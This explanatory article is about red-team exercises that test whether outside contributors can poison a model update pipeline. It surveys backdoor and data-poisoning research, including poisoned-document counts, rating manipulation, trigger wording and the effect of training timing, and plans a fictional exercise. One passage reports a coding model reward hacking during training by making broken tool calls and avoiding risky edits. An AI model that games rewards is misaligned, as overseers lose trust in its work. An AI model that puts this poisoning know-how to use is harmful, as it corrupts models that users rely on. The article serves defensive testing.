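# Red-team exercises that test whether outside contributors can manipulate a model update pipeline

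## What is a model update pipeline, and who outside can change it?

A model update pipeline is the series of steps an AI developer takes to collect data, retrain a model on it, check the result and deploy the new version. Much of the data comes from people the developer does not employ, who write web pages, rate answers, label examples, publish code and release models of their own. An outside contributor is anyone who supplies such material without staff access to the pipeline.

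Most of these people don't intend to manipulate the model, but anyone who supplies training material has some influence over the result, and someone could use that influence deliberately. A red-team exercise is an authorised attack that a defender stages on its own systems to learn whether a real one would work. On a model update pipeline, the testers submit material through the routes open to an outside contributor, then check whether the next model behaves as they intended. They plant a test marker, which is a harmless behaviour very unlikely to arise by chance, in place of the harmful content an attacker would plant.

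### One contribution, step by step

Take a hobbyist with a website on bicycle repair who, on every page, calls one common tool by a name he made up.

The first stage is collection, in which a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) fetches the hobbyist's site and the developer stores a copy. If the hobbyist later corrects or deletes his pages, the developer's copy doesn't change.

Next the developer filters the text, using software to remove duplicates, spam and anything that scores badly on some measure of quality. Nobody tells the hobbyist whether his text was removed. If he had pasted one paragraph onto five hundred pages, this step would probably remove most of the copies.

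The remaining text is used for training, which has several stages. The model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, it is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Training on each passage slightly adjusts the weights to make that passage more probable, so the model becomes a little more likely to produce the invented name when bicycle chains come up.

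Post-training, the stages after pretraining, turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training as pretraining, but on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself, and each attempt gets a score, called the reward, from a program or a person's reaction. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

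Few developers publish which of these they use and in what order. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, is a partial exception. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that began as another company's model. Its further training did not include DPO and consisted of more pretraining on mostly code, a short phase of SFT, and then RL on simulated coding tasks.

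The bicycle pages enter at pretraining, so every later stage works with weights that were trained partly on them. A newly trained model must then pass release checks before it reaches users. These tests mostly cover what the developer thought to measure, and probably no one wrote a question about the hobbyist's tool. The hobbyist can't learn anything about what became of his pages until the developer deploys the model and he can ask it about bicycle chains. His questions and his reactions to the answers may then become data for the next round.

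Unwanted data can get through collection and filtering, and compromise a later check, without any attacker. Cursor runs release checks on CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions, and the Cursor Research Team argued that using private sessions completely avoids contamination from training data. A few months later, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its announcement of a newer model, that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally been included in training and had given the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the size of the effect was unclear, left the score out of its results and removed the data for future models.

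### Who the outside contributors are

The hobbyist is one kind of outsider, and a rather blind one. Others enter at later stages and see more, or control more.

| Outside contributor | Where the material enters | What they control | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of public web pages | Mostly pretraining | The text, the number of pages, the date of each change | Whether a crawler took a copy, whether filters kept it, how much other text surrounds it |
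| Users who rate answers | Preference training and RL | Their prompts, their ratings or acceptances, the files they have open | How the developer turns reactions into rewards, how many other users share the batch |
| Paid labellers | SFT, preference training, the scoring of RL attempts | The example answers they write, the choices they make between answers | Who else judges the same item, which items are hidden checks on their work |
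| Contributors of code | Pretraining, and coding tasks built from real repositories | Files, comments and tests in the projects that accept their changes | Which repositories the developer uses, and which version of each |
| Publishers of models or datasets | The starting point of someone else's training | Every weight or record in what they publish | Who downloads it, what further training follows, which checks the result must pass |

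The categories overlap in practice. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a user who turns off Privacy Mode allows the company to store codebase data, prompts and editor actions and to train models on them. A codebase usually contains other people's work, so a programmer who has never opened Cursor could have code in its training data because a stranger opened the project there with Privacy Mode off. With it on, Cursor commits not to train on the user's data. Teams have it on by default, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, so the people whose sessions enter training are probably more often individual account holders than corporate ones, and an individual account is also the easiest kind for an outsider to get.

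The last row of the table carries the most control by some distance. The company that publishes a base model has set every weight in it before the next developer starts work. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the company Moonshot with just over a trillion weights, and kept the same starting point for the successor, as it explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. It picked Kimi K2.5 on internal measures of how well candidate models predicted its own code, what they knew about coding and how well they tracked the state of a program, together with how they would run in service. Nothing suggests that Moonshot planted anything. But these are measures of ability, and a base model with a hidden behaviour could do well on all of them. (Model files can also attack the computer that loads them, which is a different problem and calls for different checks.)

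Control over a tiny share of the data may be enough, too: in experiments, a few hundred documents have sufficed to plant a behaviour.

### A pipeline that retrains every few hours

How much an outsider can learn, and how often they can try, depends on how quickly the model is updated. The fastest update cycle with a public description is Cursor's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrained its coding model on users' reactions and shipped an improved version as often as every five hours. The text of the post gives no date, but Daily Dose of DS, an online machine learning course, places it in March 2026.

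Each cycle starts with the deployed checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Software in the editor records what users do with the model's output. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from these interactions and turn them into rewards, which a training step uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint against its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if they show no significant regressions. Cursor keeps the cycles short because the method works best when the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Old data makes it more likely that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps.

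Jackson and colleagues compared groups of users and found modest gains. Composer 1.5's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%.

What does one user contribute to such an update? Cursor had already used the technique on Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, and there the arithmetic is public. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

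0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training pushes the model to show suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance, and to withhold the rest.

Suppose that honest users accept some suggestion 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.05, so the model learns not to show it. If a fraction *f* of the people who see it always accept it, regardless of merit, the acceptance rate rises to 0.20 + 0.80*f*. Once *f* exceeds 6.25%, or one user in sixteen, the rate passes 25% and the model learns to show the suggestion instead. Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the one in this toy calculation. Tab also handled over 400 million requests a day, so one person's clicks would have little effect in a common situation. They would matter more in a rare one, where few other people see the suggestion. Neither post discusses users who respond in bad faith.

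That omission matters for one of Cursor's arguments. Models in training often learn to collect reward without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases. Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model drifted towards making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it escape the penalty. Later it drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems. It argues that such tricks are harder to sustain in live training than in simulated training, because real users with work to finish will object. That is a fair point about those users, but a user who wants to plant a behaviour gives misleading objections and approvals, and the pipeline treats both as information about quality.

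The five-hour cycle was a documented design in early 2026, but it is unclear whether it still runs. The published results concern Composer 1.5, and Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded in July that Cursor had taken down the documentation for that model and for Composer 2. Cursor does not mention live retraining in its announcement of Composer 2.5, nor does its research team in the main text of the Composer 2 report, although accounts of how a model was trained before release need not cover later retraining. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the firm, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November. None of these sources establishes whether the cycle continued. Cursor did keep using user data for training after the spring. It said that the training data for Grok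 4.5 included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it records of how developers and coding agents work together.

Most developers update their models far less often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain observe that other providers mostly train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. An outsider then gets three or four chances a year to see whether a contribution had any effect, and the developer has months in which someone might look at the data. A pipeline that produces a checkpoint every five hours could give an outsider about 1,750 chances a year. The outsider can try something in the morning and look for the effect by evening, and no person can read the data in between, so automatic checks have to do nearly all the screening. Frequent updates also help the defender, because a bad version need not stay in service for long. In a slow pipeline, a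 planted behaviour that gets past the release checks may stay in use until the next named release, unless the developer notices it and goes back to the old model.

### Poisoning, backdoors and two rates

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The bicycle site would count if its owner had invented the name for that purpose. The narrower term "backdoor" means a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing.

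Testers measure a backdoor with two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of relevant test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour; for a backdoor, these are the inputs that contain the trigger. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows that behaviour.

Say the test marker is an invented word that the model should add to the end of its answer whenever a question mentions an invented town. The testers ask 200 questions that name the town and find the word in 184 answers, an ASR of 92%. They then ask 1,000 questions that don't name the town and find the word in 3 answers, a false trigger rate of 0.3%. The ASR means little without the false trigger rate, because if the word had appeared in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary answers, the model would have learned to use it in most answers and there would be no real backdoor. Even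 a rate of 0.3% is noticeable at scale, since a million ordinary requests a day would produce 3,000 stray words, and some users would surely complain.

The testers can't tell from either rate where the behaviour came from, so they also need a control run, which repeats the same training without the injected material. They choose such an odd marker because the control run should almost never produce it.

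### Testing the process that makes the next model

Red-teaming a language model more commonly means searching for prompts that make a finished model misbehave. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a successful prompt has no effect on the next user. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for NIST, the US standards institute. A NIST presentation on the subject distinguishes attacks on a model in use (inference time) from attacks on what a model learns (training time). It lists fine-tuning and openly published models among the routes for training-time attacks.

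An end-to-end exercise belongs to the second group. The testers submit their marker as an outsider would, let the pipeline collect, filter, train, check and deploy (or stop just short of real users), and then measure the resulting model. This tests the crawler's selection, the filters, the reward calculation, the release checks and the judgement of whoever approves the release. If the marker never reaches the model, the result is useful if the testers can tell which step stopped it.

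Prompting a finished model is a poor substitute for testing the pipeline. A tester who does not know the trigger would have to find it by chance, and there are far too many possible inputs to try. A clean result also applies only to the version tested. If the pipeline updates the model every five hours, a tester who probes one version for two days will report on a model that is nine or ten versions old.

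The end-to-end test costs more because it needs at least one training run and usually a control run. The developer's own testers can also look up things that a real outsider does not know, such as which pages the crawler takes and how the reward works, which are listed in the last column of the table. If a marker gets through because the testers had read the filter's rules, the result is evidence of what an insider can do. A prompting test mostly avoids this problem.

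## How much outside data does it take to change a model?

Testers who want to plant a marker first have to decide how many items to submit. If they submit too few, the model won't pick up the marker, and they may wrongly credit the pipeline's defences. Researchers used to give the amount as a percentage of the training data, and by that measure an outsider looked nearly powerless. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier experiments, an outsider would have to supply 260 million tokens of a 260-billion-token pretraining set, or some 155,000 web pages of about 1,700 tokens each. Few people could publish that many without someone noticing.

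Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a percentage is the right measure. They pretrained models of four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination with three random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a training run), which produced 72 models.

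The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

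Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A tester who found that 250 documents were enough for the small model, and used the same percentage for the large one, would have prepared more than 5,000.

### Why the count matters more than the share

The model trains on text in batches, and each batch containing a poisoned document pushes the weights towards the planted behaviour. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo the change. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution by ordinary text.

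Souly and colleagues tested data poisoning on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight model from these saved versions, using poisoned examples to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave about the same attack success rate once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant, that number worked early, halfway through and near the end of pretraining, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference either.

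In one exception, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers guess that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, and each batch produces only one. A real outsider's documents would rarely land in the same batch, so this probably matters little outside the laboratory.

The count also dominated in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a curve to the results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *b* for the number of poisoned examples:

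ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

For the ASR to stay the same as *n* grows, 0.86^*b* × ln *n* must stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, so *b* must rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. Three or four extra poisoned examples therefore make up for a hundredfold larger dataset. The curve is only a rough summary. It can't exceed 86%, although one poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

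The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate for the switch to German passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

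The developer's training settings matter too. On GPT-3.5, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90. On Llama, timing also mattered, and examples worked best when spread evenly through the run. A block of 100 or more at the end also worked at a constant learning rate, but it failed when the rate declined over the run because the last adjustments were too small. The effect of a block at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed.

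The figure of 250 is not universal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They played a publisher who trains an agent to take an action the user had not requested, then releases it. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold was far higher. The model never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common only from about 1,000, roughly ten times the number it took to make GPT-3.5 switch to German. The behaviour, trigger, model and training method all differed, so it's hard to say which accounts for the gap.

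The share of poisoned data did affect the false trigger rate. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the behaviour showed it on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An outsider who contributes a tiny fraction of the data gets the favourable ratio without having to add clean examples.

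### An outsider who can only rate answers

The attackers in these experiments wrote the training examples themselves. A user who rates answers has less control, because the model writes the text. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what such a user could achieve.

The researchers simulated an attacker who wrote prompts that got the model to give a true statement on some attempts and a false one, describing an animal that doesn't exist, on others. The attacker then rated the false statement up and the true one down. The researchers mixed 200 of these poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained it using KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single answers rather than the pairs of answers that DPO needs.

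The researchers then asked both models questions with two options, one true and one false. The original model chose the false option 5% of the time. The trained model chose it 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question of interest. For comparison, the researchers gave an attacker direct access to the training data, so the attacker could put the false answer right beside the question, and the rate reached 97%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a release check based on such a test would have missed the manipulation.

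To test how much poisoned data the attack needed, Hillel and colleagues switched to false financial news and varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned ratings. Even against 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up 39 percentage points from 34% before any poisoning. The starting rate was that high because small models tend to make things up about the markets. The researchers suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel the poisoned ones because the poisoned ratings all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary ratings push in unrelated directions.

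A model that didn't know which option was true would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore clearly shows that the attack removed the model's preference for the true statement, but not necessarily that the model came to believe the false one. The 65% result is better evidence that it did, and the 97% result is hard to explain any other way. Multiple choice is also an easy test for a planted claim, because the question contains the false statement and the model only has to select it. Most people who use an assistant ask open questions, which require the model to produce the claim unaided.

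The attack mostly failed on open questions. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its ordinary answers about both the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, 5,000 of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Attackers with direct access to the data had needed only 200 poisoned examples to get the false answer 93% of the time on open questions.

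In code, however, with the same 200 poisoned ratings, the model used a known insecure pattern in 60% of its free-form solutions. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned the pattern and the ratings only had to make it more common, whereas the invented animal contradicted what the model would otherwise output. If that's right, outsiders who can only give ratings can more easily reinforce a model's existing bad behavior than teach it new facts.

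The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* in the listing for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, claims that preference training can durably change a model's knowledge and that the effects hold under both KTO and DPO. The figures for DPO are much weaker, though, at about 11% in multiple choice and 5% on open questions. The workshop poster gives the same 65% as the paper for the invented animal, but 86.7% for false news, where the paper has 80.7%. On open questions, it reports 11% for the animal and 8% for the news, and only with large volumes of training data.

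The prompts also got GPT-5, a much stronger model, to produce the false statement in 43% of attempts. The researchers could not retrain GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so they have evidence from a model of that class for only the first half of the attack.

### The same dose in 22 models

An outsider who supplies complete preference pairs, as a paid labeller might, has more control than one who only rates answers. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks of this kind on 22 open models, most of them now several generations old. In the first, they altered 3% of the pairs so that the model would mention a particular company or political subject whenever a trigger phrase appeared. In the second, they altered 5% of the pairs to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, again only after the trigger. They trained the models mainly with DPO and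 measured each attack's effect by subtracting the results of a model trained the same way on clean data.

The first attack increased mentions by anywhere from less than 1 to 82 percentage points, averaged over four targets, and size did not predict the increase.

| Model family | Sizes (billions of weights) | Average increase in mentions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 |
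| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 |

The same model could look safe or highly vulnerable depending on the target. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, mentions of Tesla rose by 4 points and mentions of Starbucks by 95. The trigger phrase mattered as much. With Tesla as the target in Llama-3-8B, one phrase raised mentions by 6 points and another by 97 at the same dose. Phrases that looked out of place in the surrounding text tended to work best. The second attack lowered helpfulness a good deal in every model but lowered honesty much less.

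Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency rose in a straight line with the poisoned share *r*. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fit was

ln *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41,

where *f* is the frequency of mentions (with natural logarithms, which roughly match the measurement at 3%). Without poison the formula gives 0.06%. At a dose of 0.1% it gives 0.07%, at 1% about 0.25%, at 3% about 4.5%, and at 5% nearly 79%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. For this target, their own curve suggests that small doses do almost nothing and that a modest increase near the top of the range changes everything. The size of the dataset stayed fixed, so the count and the share rose together, and the experiment can't separate them.

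### When honest data covers the same ground

Theoretical work on preference data seems to contradict the constant count. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who reverses existing preference labels to steer DPO towards a chosen result. They worked with a simplified class of models in which each reversed label shifts the total push on the weights by a fixed amount, at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO. If the honest data pushes away from the attacker's target with strength *G*, the attacker has to reverse at least

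*G* / (2β)

labels. With *G* = 40 and β = 0.1, for example, that is 200. Twice as much honest data of the same kind roughly doubles *G*, and with it the minimum number of reversed labels. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result for attackers who add new pairs, in which the number they need grows in proportion to the original dataset.

The two sets of results probably describe different situations. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the clean text was almost unrelated to the trigger, so adding more of it did little to counter the attack. The ordinary ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* were not about the invented animal either. When honest contributors also supply data about the attackers' target, each of them adds to *G*, and the attackers' share matters again. The toy calculation for Cursor's Tab feature is an example, because the attackers needed a fixed share of the people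 who saw a suggestion. This explanation fits the published results, but none of these experiments was designed to test it.

Almost no honest data competes with a marker as odd as the testers', so it is close to the easiest case for an attacker. If 250 documents are enough to plant an invented word in the model, the testers learn something about obscure topics and unusual triggers, but little about whether an outsider could change the model's answers on a subject that thousands of people write about. A second marker on a well-covered but harmless subject, such as an odd preference between two common baking methods, would give them a comparison.

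### Choosing the amounts

Based on these figures, testers could reasonably plant between about 50 and 2,000 documents or examples, with the most closely spaced test sizes between 100 and 1,000. These counts include only items that reach training. If the pipeline discards four out of five submissions, testers would need to submit 1,250 items to get 250 into training. Ratings may need a higher maximum, particularly for open questions, which testers should measure, because 5,000 poisoned ratings achieved only 16% in *LLM Hypnosis*.

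Testing a single amount of injected data gives an ambiguous answer. A tester who had injected 100 documents into one of Souly and colleagues' models would have reported that the pipeline resisted manipulation, while one who had injected 250 would have reported that it was easy to manipulate. It is more useful to find the range in which the behaviour begins to appear, because the developer can compare that range with how much one outsider could plausibly submit.

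Near the threshold, chance largely determines how well an attack works. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models with the same data and settings but different seeds, and got ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, the error that developers watch during a run, was almost identical in all four, so it didn't reveal the difference. Testers therefore need several runs for each intermediate amount of data. Testing five amounts with three seeds each would take fifteen training runs, plus any control runs, and few developers would pay for that at full scale. A cheaper design would plant several unrelated markers in the same run, each in a different amount. The experiments above planted one behaviour at a time, so testers would first have to check that the markers don't interfere with one another.

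The obvious way to save resources is to test on a smaller model. Souly and colleagues' pretraining results give some support for this, since the same 250 documents worked across a twentyfold range of model sizes. But the behaviour they planted was producing gibberish, which is about as simple as a behaviour gets, and their largest model had 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not establish that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model, which would be far larger.

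In *PoisonBench*, the same poisoned share produced a 16-point effect in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and a 78-point effect in the 14-billion-parameter version, so a developer who tested only the smaller model might have underestimated the risk. Testing a small Llama-2 model would have led to the opposite error. Testers can still use a small model to check that the trigger wording works at all and that their measurement detects it. To find the threshold, they need at least one run on the production model, with the production learning rate and schedule.

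## How is an end-to-end exercise planned?

Testers should finish a full plan, including the number of items to submit, before they submit anything. For example, suppose a company sells workshop tools and runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. (The company and its numbers are fictional.) Every Sunday night, the company gathers about 20,000 conversations that customers rated highly that week, filters them, and uses what remains for a round of SFT on the previous week's model. The new version goes through release checks on Monday and reaches customers on Tuesday.

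The company's testers want to know whether a customer could change what the assistant tells other customers. They invent a tool called the Orvane wrench and a false claim that it was named after a lighthouse keeper. They plan to hold 200 conversations in which the assistant states this claim, and to rate each one highly.

### Writing the plan

The testers should ask a specific question, such as whether someone with ordinary customer accounts can make next week's version of the assistant repeat a false claim about an obscure product to people who ask about it. No single exercise could justify answering no to a question as broad as "Can outsiders manipulate our model?" The testers should also write down which decision depends on the result, such as whether to leave ratings from new accounts out of training.

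Next they describe the contributor they are imitating. NIST's taxonomy is useful here. *WAPP* (2026), a study of a web firewall that learns its rules from live traffic, describes the taxonomy as organised around the attacker's goals, capabilities, knowledge and adaptation, and draws on it to define its own attacker. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, described an attacker who can only publish text. This attacker could add documents up to a fixed limit, but could not choose when the model would see them, did not know the model's design and had no influence over post-training.

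They also kept to the description when it was inconvenient. A chat model expects conversations in a particular format, and an outsider would not know which one the developer planned to use. So the researchers wrote their poisoned conversations in the formats of five other models, none of which matched that of the model they were testing. The tool company's testers need to limit themselves in a similar way, and the easiest way is to have a colleague who has never seen the filter's rules write the conversations.

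The attack budget, such as the amount of poisoned data, should be based on what the imitated contributor could really obtain. Zhang and colleagues tested poison amounting to 0.1% of the pretraining data and then checked whether anyone could supply that much. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the text in English Wikipedia in time for a scheduled copy. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training data, so by that estimate an attacker could poison a little under 0.3% of the total, more than the 0.1% they tested.

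At the tool company, accounts are the scarce resource. If customers seldom rate more than five conversations a week, supplying 200 in one week requires 40 accounts. Creating them takes an afternoon if each needs only an email address, and much more work if each needs a purchase. The testers should record this effort with the budget, because the number of conversations is of little use to the company without an estimate of how hard they are to supply.

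The marker has to be easy to score, as well as harmless and odd. Some published markers, called canaries, are meant to reveal whether a model trained on a particular text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compared five kinds, including rare words and unusual code, and found detection rates from 51% for inverted word order to 60% for odd phrases. Those rates are too low for an exercise that has to give a clear answer. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) did far better with secret responses to secret prompts. With poison making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, it detected the secret with a probability of error below one in 10^55. But customers presumably wouldn't type a secret prompt, so this method can prove that the data entered training without showing that an outsider can change an answer anybody reads. The lighthouse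 keeper marker does show that, and testers can score most answers by searching for one word.

Planting several markers in one run has some precedent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors into a single pretraining run alongside several unrelated experiments. However, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that adding more canaries to a fine-tuning set can greatly increase how much a model memorises, which makes the reading for any one canary hard to interpret. One marker at a time is therefore safer for a company that trains every week, but a developer with one large run a year has little choice but to combine them.

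The plan must also list the stages the exercise covers, and the testers should measure the attack success rate after each one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted behaviours through pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL. The attack success rate was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format the trigger would later appear in. Testers who had stopped there would have reported that the poison had failed. At the tool company, the stages are rating, collection, filtering, SFT, release checks and approval of the new version. The exercise ends on Monday evening, before the model reaches customers.

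Planners need to decide who will know about the exercise. Staff who review suspicious conversations will look harder than usual if they hear about the test, but if nobody knows, someone may treat it as a real attack and halt the product. Under TIBER-EU, the European framework for imitating real attackers against banks and other financial firms, a small control team is informed and the defenders are not. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, prefer openness. They want attackers and defenders to work together without blame, and they object to exercises that collect "gotcha" moments.

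Deciding who should know about the test is easier for a retraining pipeline than for a bank, because most of the steps are automatic and software behaves the same whether or not its owners know about a test. Secrecy matters only where a person makes a decision. The tool company could tell the head of security, the engineer who can stop a training run and a lawyer beforehand, and tell the reviewers and the manager who approves releases only after the test is over. Those three should have a list of the 200 conversations so that they can check within minutes whether an alarm is about the test.

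To trace each conversation, the testers record its text, account and time. The company's systems need to show whether the conversation was collected, which rule removed it if one did, and which model version was trained on it. The testers should also keep the test questions and complete answers, because a score can't be rechecked without them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden behaviours in AI models, recommends that developers keep signed records of every checkpoint with its data sources, training settings and test results. Without records like these, nobody can interpret a clean result. Many companies would probably learn at this point that they can't trace a conversation from the rating button to the model, and they should fix that before spending money on the rest of the exercise.

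Finally, the testers must set the criteria for pass and fail before they see any results. In the experiments on user ratings by Hillel and colleagues, the attack looked strong on multiple-choice questions but mostly failed on open questions, so someone who picked the test after seeing the results could report either outcome.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. That suits research, but with enough test questions even a trivial difference becomes measurable, so a company also needs a minimum size. Suppose the tool company's testers will ask 300 open questions about the Orvane wrench. If the model from the control run never mentions a lighthouse keeper, its true rate *p* of doing so is probably below 1%, because

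(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05,

which means that a model with a rate of 1% would get through all 300 questions without a mention only one time in twenty. The testers then set the bar at 5%, or 15 answers. A model with a true rate of 1% would reach 15 less than once in a million tries, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

Each safeguard has its own pass criterion. The filter passes if it removes at least 190 of the 200 conversations, since as few as 20 examples were enough to change GPT-3.5 at one training setting. The release check passes if it stops any version above the 5% threshold. The testers should also say in advance what counts as inconclusive. For instance, if the filter's log for that Sunday is missing, the testers can't tell from a clean model whether the filter worked, but they will be strongly tempted to call it a pass.

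### Full runs, staged runs and discussion

The plan above is for a full run, the only form of exercise that tests every step together. It is also cheap for the tool company, which already trains every week and needs only an isolated copy of the run and a control.

An exercise on a large pretraining run is far more expensive and harder to carry out. The testers would have to publish their pages months ahead and hope that a crawler collected them, and the developer can't repeat the run to check whether the result was due to chance. Banerjee and Aarne, who propose that the US government organise broadly similar attacks on AI developers, say they are "uncertain how to red team" poisoned pretraining data. Post-training may remove the planted behaviour, in which case the exercise has shown little. If it doesn't, the developer may have to restart the run, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially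 catastrophic. If the planted behaviour is only a harmless marker, the developer could probably keep the model, but it would knowingly ship an altered one. Nobody seems to have published an end-to-end exercise on a live pipeline of any size.

In a staged run, the testers place the marker directly into a later stage, such as the SFT data, instead of submitting it through the public channel. They can do this on a copy of the pipeline, vary how much they insert, and repeat the run with different seeds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using separate test systems like this rather than production, though they aren't confident that the tests would be realistic enough. They would give the attackers every advantage in the early rounds, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and remove these advantages in later rounds. This order can save work, because if testers with every advantage can't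 plant the marker, an outsider who knows less is unlikely to manage it, and the company can skip the later rounds.

A staged run can't show whether an outsider's material would have arrived, and skipping a stage can distort what happens in the stages that remain. Suppose the tool company's filter would have kept 60 of the 200 conversations. A staged run with all 200 would then overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot, because the effect rises so sharply near the threshold. To avoid this, planners can first send the conversations through collection and filtering without training on them, then stage the run with the 60 that survive. The run should use those particular 60 because a filter that removes the most blatant examples may leave ones that teach the model less.

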